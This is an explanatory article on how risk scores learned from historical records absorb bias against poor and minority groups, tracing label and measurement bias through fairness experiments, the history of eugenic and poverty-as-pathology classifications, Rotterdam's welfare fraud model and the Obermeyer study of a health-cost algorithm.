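# How scoring models learn bias from historical data, and how they come to mark poor communities as costly or unfit

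## What a risk score is and how a model learns one from past records

A risk score is a number that ranks people, households or places by the predicted chance or size of some outcome. Lenders use risk scores to decide who gets a loan, courts to decide whom to hold before trial, and child-welfare agencies to decide which reports of neglect to follow up. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives hiring, advertising, public health and welfare eligibility as further examples. Programmers usually build the scores by fitting a statistical model to records of past cases. Those records include earlier decisions about whom to watch, treat, pay for or punish, and many of those decisions affected poor people. Because of how poor people were treated in the past, a model fitted to these records can predict, for example, that a poor family will neglect its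 children or that a poor district will cost too much to serve. Whether this happens depends on details that people often group under the word "bias".

A risk score can be a fixed formula that isn't learned from data. The body mass index, for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a doctor who uses it to judge the risk of diabetes is using a risk score. A score can also be learned from the records of many past patients, by looking up how many had diabetes at each height and weight. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) call the ideal version of this a "statistical lookup table" in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness.

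### From a table of past cases to a score

Here is such a lookup table for an invented child-welfare agency with records on 1,000 households.

| Received benefits | Moved home in past year | Households | Neglect cases opened in the next year | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |
| No | Yes | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |

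The inputs are the recorded facts from which the model computes the score, here benefits and moves. The label is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict, here an opened case. The target is what the agency wants to know, which is whether a child is suffering serious neglect. (Technical authors often call the label the "target variable", which hides the difference between label and target.) The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Overall, 6 per cent of households have an opened case, with about 13 per cent among those on benefits and about 3 per cent among the rest.

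Each household with a case counts as 1 and each household without one counts as 0, and the model's scores are those that minimize the total squared distance from these values. In the bottom row, a score of r gives a squared error of 20(1 − r)² for the twenty households with a case and 80r² for the eighty without. The total is 25 at r = 0.5 and 17 at r = 0.1, and it is lowest, at 16, when r = 0.2, which is the share of households in that row with a case. In every row, the error is smallest when the score equals the recorded frequency of cases.

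Suppose that serious neglect occurred in 5 per cent of the households in every row, though the agency cannot know this. A score of 0.05 for every household would then be correct, but its total error against the label is 56.5, compared with 53.3 for the fitted scores. Fitting therefore replaces the correct score with scores that put a household with benefits and a recent move at ten times the risk of a household with neither. The fitted scores also look good on the usual measure of ranking, the AUC, which is the chance that a random household with the outcome gets a higher score than a random household without it, with ties counting half. Their AUC is 0.74 against the label but 0.5 against actual neglect, which is no better than guessing, and nothing in the 1,000 records would reveal this.

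A better fitting method does not solve the problem by itself. In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare two patterns a model might learn: smoking is associated with cancer, and girls like pink. People regard the first as knowledge and the second as a stereotype. That distinction rests on social norms and moral judgment, and a learning algorithm has no general way to draw it.

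Real models differ from the table mainly in size. Thirty yes-or-no inputs produce over a billion possible rows, and nearly all of them have no past records, so the model has to estimate their risk from similar cases. Logistic regression gives each input a weight and adds up the weights of the inputs answered yes. A random forest averages the results of many branching sets of yes-or-no questions. Both methods still approximate the frequencies in the label column.

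A score becomes a decision once somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the agency acts. If p is the chance of a case, a visit is worthwhile when p times the harm of missing a case exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a needless visit. An agency that thinks a miss is twelve times as bad as a needless visit should act above 1/13, or about 0.08. In the table, it would visit all 300 households on benefits and nobody else, and 260 of those 300 had no case. If a miss is only six times as bad, the threshold rises to about 0.14 and the number of visits falls to 100. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the agency visits no one. Managers have to choose the ratio by making a value judgment, because it can't be learned from past cases.

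Choosing the label is also a judgment, and often a hurried one. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they choose an outcome to predict. Most had to use whatever columns already existed, as when a health programme uses the cost of care to stand in for the need for it. They weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, resources and how well the label would carry over to other settings. Some replaced a label when it proved hard to predict, which is risky. In the invented agency, the two inputs predict opened cases quite well but don't predict actual neglect at all, so a team that chose the more predictable label would choose the wrong one.

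### Three different things called bias

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) begins with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She collects more records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. The other builds a model to rate job applicants, using their CVs and the ratings people gave to earlier candidates. It rates few women as suitable, so he also collects more data on women, but this makes no difference. More data improved the first model because it had been trained on too few examples of women, but the second had learned from prejudiced ratings, and the added data contained the same prejudice.

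"Biased data" covers both of these cases and a further one in which the records contain no mistake. Suppose the label is eviction, the courts record every eviction correctly, and households on benefits lose their homes more often because they have less money. The model will accurately rank these households as higher risk. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, meaning unequal conditions that show up even in accurate data. Mitchell and colleagues call it societal bias and consider what would happen if crime could be measured perfectly. The data would have no statistical bias but would still be biased in the normative sense, since crime rates also reflect how a society defines crime. This kind of bias may have no technical fix. Much depends on how the score is used, because the same eviction score could direct rent support to a family or help a landlord turn it away.

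The job ratings are a case of measurement bias, in which the record is wrong in different ways for different groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factories where managers count errors to judge the quality of work. Suppose the workers at each of two sites make 100 errors, but inspectors check 80 per cent of the output at the first site and 20 per cent at the second. The records will show about 80 errors at the first site and 20 at the second, so the first site's workers will look four times as careless. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending, where some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal institutions and so understate the record of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally.

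The heart-attack model fitted one group worse than another, though it had neither of these problems. This can happen because the group is small in the data, or because the same input means different things in different groups. For example, an unusual name may be a sign of a fake account in a culture where most people share a few common names, but a popular name is more suspicious where names are often unique. A rule learned mostly from the first culture will fail in the second. Average accuracy can hide the failure. If 5 per cent of people belong to a group for which the model errs 43 per cent of the time, and it errs 3 per cent of the time for everyone else, the overall error rate is still 5 per cent. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically how standard training can end up close to a predictor that has learned only the majority's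 traits, and how much more training it takes to move away from it.

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm. Besides historical and measurement bias, three others can make a model fit poorly. Representation bias means that the data contain too few examples of a group. Aggregation bias means that one model is used for groups that need different ones. Learning bias means that a technical choice, such as making the model more compact, widens the gap between groups. The remaining two arise after fitting. Evaluation bias means that the test data do not resemble the people whom the model will score. Deployment bias means that people use the score for a purpose it was not designed for, as when courts use a prediction of reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence.

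They also write the process as a chain of functions, which shows why the second colleague failed. A function s selects the people who end up in the data. Functions r and t turn their real characteristics X and real outcomes Y into the recorded versions X′ and Y′. The users want a rule that predicts Y from X, but the model learns one that predicts Y′ from X′. Collecting more data changes only s, and each new record still passes through the same r and t.

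Lists of this kind have kept growing. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) lists thirty types of bias, sixteen ways to check for them, and twenty countermeasures. The catalogue is useful, but it does little to help an assessor with limited time decide where to look first.

### Which faults do the most damage

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested that question by deliberately damaging seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. Five are tables: Adult (US census records, predicting income above $50,000), COMPAS (reoffending by defendants), Crime (violent crime in US communities), Folktables (employment) and German (credit risk). The other two contain medical images: chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k). The team damaged only the data used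 to build the models, not the test data, and repeated each run ten times.

To create under-representation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed some or all of that group's favourable labels, such as "good credit risk", to unfavourable ones. They then measured the gap between the two groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model classifies correctly. For the medical images, the "favourable" outcome is having the condition, because those people then get attention. The table gives the average gaps for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images. Its last column shows, as an AUC, how well the other inputs reveal group membership. Inputs that reveal it are called proxy inputs, or proxies.

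| Dataset and group trait | Gap with no damage | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of labels flipped | All flipped | Proxy strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
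| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing four-fifths of the disadvantaged group changed no gap by more than 0.03. Flipping a fifth of the favourable labels did more harm in most cases, and for women in the Adult data it produced as wide a gap as leaving women out altogether. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasised under-representation in training data. Their results support this when a group has few records, but less strongly when it has none. In the Adult data, a random forest trained without women correctly classified 34 per cent of the high-earning women in the test set, down from 54 per cent.

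Label bias led to the widest gaps between groups where the inputs were strong proxies for group membership. False labels can disadvantage one group in particular only if the model's inputs reveal who belongs to it. The four comparisons with proxy strength above 0.9 also have the four widest gaps in the "all flipped" column, and when the team removed the most revealing inputs one by one, flipped labels had less effect on the gap. But false labels can still do harm when proxies are weak. In the COMPAS data, the gap stayed small because the false labels affected both groups. Flipping all the favourable labels of Black defendants lowered the true positive rate from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants.

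Ceccon and colleagues also report that, when a fifth of the labels are flipped, it may be better for a group to be missing from the training data than present in it. The averages support this in six of the eight comparisons, but only the difference for marital status is larger than the variation between runs.

The experiment has several limitations. The researchers added no faults to the test data, but the data may already have had some. The COMPAS label, for instance, is based on rearrest, so the figures measure only the harm from the added faults. The team also flipped labels at random, which real caseworkers and police officers are unlikely to do. None of the comparisons is between poor and richer people, so the results apply to poverty only if the same mechanism operates there. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the findings to neglect inclusion. They suggest reserving scarce, well-checked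 data on disadvantaged groups for testing rather than training, because a test set with the same false labels would hide the fault.

Other experiments also found that raising a group's share of the training data does not reliably improve a model's performance for that group. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) reports this result for intensive-care records. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share from 0 to 100 per cent. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Their explanation is that a group's share matters when the model's internal representation already separates that group from the others, which would also account for the heart-attack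 case.

Newer models do not remove the difficulty either. TabPFN is a model for tabular data that comes already trained on millions of artificial tables. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) tested it on training data after removing 70 per cent of certain people, chosen partly by outcome, such as women with long working hours who might be less willing to report their income. TabPFN was more accurate than every older method on two of four datasets, and within a percentage point of the best one on the other two. But the gap in error rates between groups widened on two datasets and narrowed on the other two, as it did on the same datasets for a plain random forest.

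An assessor should therefore first check how closely the label matches the target, who recorded it, and whether they looked equally hard at every group. The assessor should then consider who is missing from the records, and after that examine the inputs, including how well they predict poverty or race. Testing the model's fit for each group is worthwhile only after these checks, and should if possible use outcomes collected independently of the original label. The last things to examine are the threshold and what staff do with the people above it.

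## Tracing how poverty came to be recorded as a personal defect

An agency that trains a model on opened neglect cases, like the invented one with 1,000 households, relies on four decisions that people made earlier. They decided what counts as neglect, how serious it must be before a caseworker opens a file, which households caseworkers would hear about, and that an open file counts against the parents rather than, for example, the landlord. Each decision can bring in the idea of poverty as pathology without leaving any sign of it in the resulting data column. This idea treats poverty as a defect of the poor person, family or neighbourhood rather than a condition they are in.

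Officials and researchers made the same four decisions on paper long before computers existed. They often published their reasons, so the old cases are easier to examine than most modern ones.

### Defining the category and setting the threshold

Charles Booth, who ran a survey of London life and labour from 1886 to 1903, published maps that coloured each street by the class of its residents. *What were the poverty maps?*, from the London School of Economics (LSE), gives the legend. Pink meant fairly comfortable, with good ordinary earnings. Light blue meant poor, with 18 to 21 shillings a week for a moderate family, and dark blue meant "Very poor, casual. Chronic want." Black, the category below that, meant "Lowest class. Vicious, semi-criminal."

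Most of the scale measured money, but its lowest colour, black, was a judgement of how people behaved. A family could drop from pink to light blue by losing wages. Anyone who reads the colours as a single ranking will take vice to be the next stage after poverty, and a programmer who coded them from 1 to 7 would build that assumption into any calculation that used the numbers.

Booth could have reported his findings about the causes of poverty without the label. According to a review on LSE's blog, two contributors to a book about his maps disagree about him. Morgan argues that Booth's research traced poverty to irregular income, accidents, illness and old age as well as low pay, while Sarah Wise finds his team "relentless" in condemning supposedly feckless behaviour. Both could be right, since investigators can record the causes of poverty accurately and still despise poor people.

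Eugenicists, who wanted to control which people had children, defined a much wider category and tried to write it into law. In 1922 Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office published a model sterilization law for American states, which Alex Wellerstein reproduces in *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*. Laughlin defined a "socially inadequate" person as one who chronically fails, compared with normal people, to be a useful member of society, whatever the cause. Most of the ten classes he listed were medical, such as the epileptic and the blind, but the tenth was the "dependent", which included orphans, the homeless, tramps and paupers. His 1914 version covered people "maintained wholly or in part by public expense", according to the Eugenics Archive's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws*, so receiving public money could be enough to put a person in the category.

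The 1922 draft also allowed a court to order sterilization if at least a quarter of a person's possible children would probably be socially inadequate through inheritance, or if at least half would carry the defect. Nobody knew how to calculate these fractions for pauperism. Laughlin's definition of social inadequacy excluded people whose incapacity came from youth, old age, curable injury or temporary illness, but only if their own family looked after them adequately. Two children equally unable to support themselves could therefore be classified differently because one had relatives with money.

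A government that wants to help poor people also needs to define a category of poverty and set a threshold for it. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* (2026) reports a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi of Peru's SISFOH system, which assesses household poverty to determine who is eligible for support. Classifying people as poor so that they can receive money need not imply anything about their character.

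### Choosing whose lives to record

In 1874 the New York Prison Association sent Robert Dugdale to inspect thirteen county jails. In one he met six people who were blood relations, though they had four different surnames. For *The Jukes* (1877), he traced their family over seven generations. He recorded 709 people, including 169 who had only married or lived with a member, and estimated the whole lineage at 1,200. Dugdale made up the name "Jukes" for a group with forty-two surnames, so he partly created the family to which a crime rate or a cost could be assigned. A family that a researcher finds through a jail will also tend to show more crime than one he finds through a parish register, even if both live in the same kind of housing.

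Dugdale accepted only official records as evidence of crime and pauperism, though he knew how bad they were. When he examined New York's criminal statistics for a second study, he found nothing reliable enough to use. The records missed embezzlers, guardians who took trust funds, and anyone who had made a deal with the police. They also understated the criminal histories of the people they included. Dugdale judged that 79 per cent of the 233 convicts he examined were habitual criminals, but the prison books identified only 26 per cent of these as such. One man listed as a second offender had been in prison sixteen times.

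Booth's team also depended on officials. The first maps used information from School Board visitors. For the revision of 1898–9, investigators walked with policemen on their beats and wrote down their own impressions and the policemen's comments. A street's class therefore depended partly on police opinion, well before American mortgage maps graded whole neighbourhoods.

Laughlin wanted a state register of everyone in a custodial institution, with names, addresses and diagnoses. Private households caring for a relative did not count as institutions. Virginia based its 1924 sterilization law on his model but limited it to inmates of state institutions who had hereditary insanity, imbecility or similar conditions. Poverty alone was not grounds for sterilization. When Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old inmate, challenged the law, her side objected that it left out the many people outside institutions.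 Justice Holmes (1927), writing for the Supreme Court in *Buck v. Bell*, answered that a law does enough if it does all it can and is extended to others as means allow. He wrote that society could prevent the "manifestly unfit" from having children, and that people like Buck "sap the strength of the State".

Holmes accepted the institution's account of Buck, her mother and her baby as three generations of "imbeciles". Officials judged Buck promiscuous, but her foster parents' nephew had allegedly raped her, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*. They also claimed that she was illegitimate, but a marriage licence at the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library shows that her parents had married ten years before her birth. According to Wellerstein, American state programmes sterilized over 64,000 people.

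### Deciding what counts as a bad outcome

Dugdale is best known for adding up what the Jukes had cost. He reached $1,308,000 over 75 years.

| Item | How Dugdale calculated it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor relief | 150 years in the almshouse at $100, 2,150 years of relief at home at $15 | $47,250 |
| Prison, arrests and trials | 140 years at $200, 250 arrests at $100 | $53,000 |
| Theft | 60 thieves for 12 years at $120 | $86,400 |
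| Maintaining prostitutes | 50 women for 15 years at $300 | $225,000 |
| Wages lost by men with venereal disease | 40 women infecting 10 men each, 3 years lost per man at $500 | $600,000 |
| Everything else | Medical treatment, early deaths, begging, interest on brothels and so on | $296,350 |

Poor relief makes up less than 4 per cent of Dugdale's total, or $630 a year for a lineage of 1,200 people living and dead. Even that figure is mostly extrapolated. He had seen 64 of 255 years of pauper records and found 800 years of relief in them. He added 350 years for relatives he had not traced, then doubled the sum to allow for the records he had not seen.

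Nearly half the total is the assumed lost wages of men who caught diseases from women in the family. Dugdale charged those losses entirely to the women. He also valued a year of a man's work at $500 and a year of a prostitute's lost labour at $125. His table has no column for what the family earned or made, although he describes three sisters who were reliable tailors and their brother, a mason, who had put $2,000 into a house and lot. Because the table counted only costs, every additional relative could make the family look worse.

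Yet Dugdale concluded that environment was "the ultimate controlling factor in determining careers", and he noticed that habits improved after local factories brought better houses. He could still be contemptuous, writing of hovels where "human maggots are spawned". Others used his evidence to blame heredity. Elisha Harris, in a foreword to the same book, traced habitual criminals almost exclusively to "degenerating stocks". Charles Davenport (1916), in his *Preface To The Jukes*, described the family's ancestors as people "whose constitution did not fit them" for an organised society. But the study he was introducing, Arthur Estabrook's *The Jukes in 1915*, conceded that Dugdale had been cautious and had not demonstrated that crime or pauperism was inherited. The sociologist Franklin Giddings had made the same point in his introduction to the 1910 edition of Dugdale's book, adding that no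 reputable scientist knew enough about human heredity to base radical reforms on it.

Welfare and child-protection agencies applied a similar standard to mothers. Drawing on feminist histories of welfare, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that governments tied benefits to an ideal of the nuclear family and judged mothers by their moral behaviour. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, Samant, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* that child-welfare agencies still punish women who do not match a particular idea of a "fit mother". They describe Samantha Johnson, who lost her housing when her college aid ran out and moved with her nine-year-old daughter into a $50-a-night hotel. An investigation followed, based on allegations of drug use and insufficient housing,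 although a housing office could have recorded the same hotel room as a family's need for a home.

Samant and colleagues also report that 61 per cent of substantiated maltreatment cases involved neglect alone, and they blame a vague definition that gives caseworkers wide discretion. The figure doesn't show how many of those cases were really about poverty, because neglect also includes children in serious danger. A single "neglect" column combines the two, so a model trained on it cannot separate them.

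### The dispute over a culture of poverty

If poor families do differ from others in how they marry, save or deal with officials, those differences could be a cause of their poverty, a response to it, or both. The anthropologist Oscar Lewis argued that they were both. *The Culture of Poverty* (Lewis, 1966) describes a way of life that some poor people develop where wages are low, unemployment is constant, few organisations serve them, and a dominant class explains low status as personal inadequacy. In Lewis's theory, then, the belief that poverty is a personal defect helps to produce the culture.

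Lewis listed about 70 traits of the culture of poverty and thought many of them sensible. A man with no steady job or property gains little from a legal marriage, and a woman who stays unmarried has a stronger claim to her children and keeps her own property. But he also believed that slum children absorb the culture's basic attitudes by the age of six or seven, and are then psychologically unready to take full advantage of better opportunities. He therefore expected the culture to be harder to undo than poverty. He excluded groups that were poor but well organised, such as India's lower castes and the Jews of eastern Europe, and guessed that only about 20 per cent of poor Americans lived in a culture of poverty.

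Charles Valentine (1969), in *Culture and Poverty*, objected that Lewis's own life histories contradicted the model and that studies of a few families could not support it. He thought Lewis's proposals were mainly about reforming poor people's habits, though Lewis might call his work an indictment of society. Valentine attributed deprivation chiefly to the structure of society and the conduct of people who were not poor. He cited Elliot Liebow's study of street-corner men, who tried to live by ordinary American values and repeatedly failed for reasons outside their control. If that is right, a man's record of short jobs and broken relationships shows what happened to him but very little about what he wants.

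Lewis replied in the same journal that he had always given priority to jobs, higher wages and a guaranteed income. He argued that even with these, many families would still have social and psychological problems and would need other help too. He also found it absurd to suppose that each generation adapts to poverty from scratch and passes nothing on. He quoted a passage where Valentine allowed that both explanations might be valid and might reinforce each other. Valentine had predicted that behaviour would change once poverty ended, which another reviewer, Ethel Boissevain, thought was as speculative as the view he attacked.

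The two theories differ most clearly about what happens after incomes rise and stay high. A welfare database mostly covers people whose incomes have not risen, so its records of partners, jobs and missed appointments fit either theory, even if a model can use them to predict outcomes. Lewis came close to proposing such a model. He thought the traits could probably be weighted and placed on a scale, and he named illiteracy, unmarried unions and the abandonment of women and children among the crucial ones.

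The concept of a culture of poverty became taboo in the 1970s because conservatives and racists had taken it up, according to Duvoux's *The Culture of Poverty Reconsidered* (2010). The sociologists who revived the subject made a smaller claim. Small, Harding and Lamont, in *Reconsidering Culture and Poverty* (2010), cite William Julius Wilson's argument that culture helps explain how poor African Americans respond to the structural conditions they face. The American Academy of Political and Social Science, which published their volume, says they reject the older view that people would stop being poor if they changed their culture. They study how poor people make sense of their situation and their options. This approach is attractive because people in the same conditions do not all act alike, which is hard to explain by conditions alone.

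The narrower version of the theory was still disputed. *Poor Reason*, which the group monochrom reposted in 2011, states in its subtitle that culture still doesn't explain poverty. In 2020 the publisher Springer retracted Lawrence Mead's *Poverty and Culture* after protests that its treatment of cultural habits was racist. Unlike the original, the revived theory requires evidence of how people understand their choices, which a model builder cannot get from a marital-status column.

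### From Dutch welfare policy to the inputs of a fraud model

From 2018 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a model from the consulting firm Accenture to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The model learned from known fraud cases and used 315 inputs. The city investigated roughly the 10 per cent of recipients ranked as highest risk. Van Schie and colleagues compared the inputs with the history of Dutch welfare.

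They describe three developments. In the 1970s, publicly funded researchers studied Surinamese and Antillean families and linked Black kinship, single motherhood and reliance on welfare. From the same decade, governments cut welfare and increasingly tied benefits to efforts to find work, and people who did not comply were suspected of fraud. Integration policy moved from preserving migrants' cultures to requiring migrants to take part in education and work. The table lists some of the model's inputs beside these developments. Each input's importance is relative to that of the recipient's age, which scores 100.

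| Input | Importance | Older policy or idea | Removed in 2021? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days since officials set a language requirement | 15.15 | Integration policy | Yes |
| Days excused from job applications for medical reasons | 13.82 | Duty to seek work | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | Nuclear family as the norm | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | Ideas of proper motherhood | No |
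| Number of children | 10.85 | Ideas of proper motherhood | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Ideas of proper motherhood | Yes |
| Number of past unmarried partners | 0.45 | Nuclear family as the norm | No |

The definition of the input establishes the link for the first two rows, since the days can be counted only because officials imposed a language requirement or a duty to apply for jobs. The link is weaker for the family inputs. Van Schie and colleagues show that these resemble the concerns of the 1970s research, but they cite no document showing that a designer or official used that research to choose an input. A welfare office may also have ordinary reasons to record how many children a claimant has. The claim that old ideas about Black and migrant mothers produced these inputs is therefore reasonable, but it rests on resemblance.

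The importance figures are also limited because they measure how much the model used an input, not whether it raised or lowered the score, and because the authors' selection omits nine of the ten most important inputs. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports found better evidence that the model disadvantaged migrant mothers. They ran the model on test profiles, and a non-Dutch mother in financial difficulty ranked among the highest risks. The city's repairs in 2021 were also incomplete because it removed the input for being a woman but kept age at first childbirth, which it calculated from the mother's age.

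Van Schie and colleagues point out that almost none of the 315 inputs had a direct causal connection to fraud. The inputs did not include how much money a person had received or whether they were entitled to it. An assessor could discover this before anyone used the model, from only the list of inputs and some knowledge of the agency's past.

The models described by van Schie and colleagues and by Samant and colleagues learned from recent government files, such as Rotterdam's known fraud cases and American counties' records of past child-welfare investigations. Neither group reports any model trained on eugenic records.

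## Choosing what the score predicts: cost, need or burden

Dugdale worked out what one family had already cost New York. A health system or welfare ministry can now train a model to predict such costs for everyone in its files. The team building the model has to choose the label first, because it judges the rest of its work by that label. It keeps an input if it helps predict the label, and it usually tests the finished model against the label too. An unsuitable label can therefore go unnoticed, as one did in the invented child-welfare agency.

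Whether a label is suitable depends on what a high score triggers. Suppose hospitals have spent less on one group than on other equally ill patients. If a high predicted cost brings extra care, the low spending makes the group look healthier than it is, and its members miss out on that care. If a high predicted cost brings a refusal or a higher price, and the group is also sicker than average, the same records make it look like a burden.

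In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied patients at a large American academic hospital, and their figures show both errors. The first two rows of the table are averages per patient per year, and the third is the first divided by the second.

| | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of care | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
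| Cost per condition | about $4,440 | about $6,280 |

Care for Black patients cost 12 per cent more than care for white patients, but Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions. An insurer that set premiums at each group's average cost would charge Black patients $902 more a year, though they had received less care for each illness. A hospital that treated cost as a measure of need would conclude that Black patients needed only 12 per cent more care.

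For the insurer, cost is both the target and the label, so there is no label bias. Any unfairness comes from historical bias, because the bills accurately record unequal conditions. The hospital's target is need, which cost understates more for one group than for the other, so using cost as the label creates label bias. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) similarly says that predicted spending can inform prices and reserves but may be the wrong basis for choosing who gets extra care.

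Missed care may also explain part of the higher cost. Black patients averaged fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 versus 4.94) but nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 versus 0.19). An insurer could end up charging people for emergencies that earlier treatment might have prevented.

### How a cost score passed over sick patients

The hospital used a commercial model to rank patients for a programme that gave those with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the model as typical of tools that American health systems apply to about 200 million people a year. The model used one year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For other patients above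 the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the model's inputs, scores and label as well as the patients' later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

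Yet the model did well on calibration, a standard check of whether people with the same score go on to have the same outcome. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 in the following year and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), cost would have passed an ordinary validity test as a label.

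The score was fair on cost and unfair on health because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. On average, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. If cost were proportional to the number of conditions, at the rates in the table above, a predicted cost of $20,000 would mean 4.5 conditions for a Black patient (20,000 ÷ 4,440) and 3.2 for a white patient (20,000 ÷ 6,280). Real costs do not rise so evenly, but the researchers measured a gap in the same direction.

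Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, call a label biased if people in different groups get the same score from the best possible predictor of that label, one that uses group membership, but differ on average in their true outcomes. Testing against the biased label will not reveal the problem, and some attempts at fairness will make it worse. For example, a cost model given patients' diagnoses and race could learn that Black patients cost $1,144 less than white patients with the same illnesses. It would then rank Black patients lower, even though its cost predictions would improve for both groups.

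Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower spending. Poor patients, even with insurance, have more trouble using care because of distance, transport, work or child care. Race can also lower spending directly, through discrimination, distrust of doctors, or doctors' beliefs about Black patients. The study did not compare patients by income, so it cannot separate the effects of poverty and race. Its findings apply to poor patients of any race to the extent that less is spent on them than on equally sick patients who are not poor.

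To measure the problem, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took the white patient just above the 97th percentile and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure shows how far the score was from ranking patients by illness, but a hospital shouldn't expect to reach it by retraining the model, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the model was predicting.

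### Training the same model on a different label

A more realistic test is to change only the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

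| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

(The 14.1 per cent comes from the researchers' own cost model, and the earlier 17.7 per cent from the commercial one.)

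The model trained on chronic conditions selected almost twice as large a share of Black patients as the cost model. It was worse at finding expensive patients, but nearly as good at finding those with high avoidable costs. These programmes work mainly by preventing crises that end in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care, so avoidable costs matter more here than total costs.

A builder can repeat this experiment with little effort by training the same model on each reasonable label and comparing who ranks highest. If the top-ranked groups differ as much as they did here, the choice of label largely determines who gets help, and it deserves more discussion than the choice of fitting method. The labels don't have to be perfect, and even a count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses.

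Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. The researchers credit the doctors with a small improvement, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9 per cent, and ignoring the cost score altogether would have raised it to 29.2 per cent.

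The researchers then contacted the model's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Some improvement on this measure was likely because the new label included health, but the change needed no new inputs or special fairness technique.

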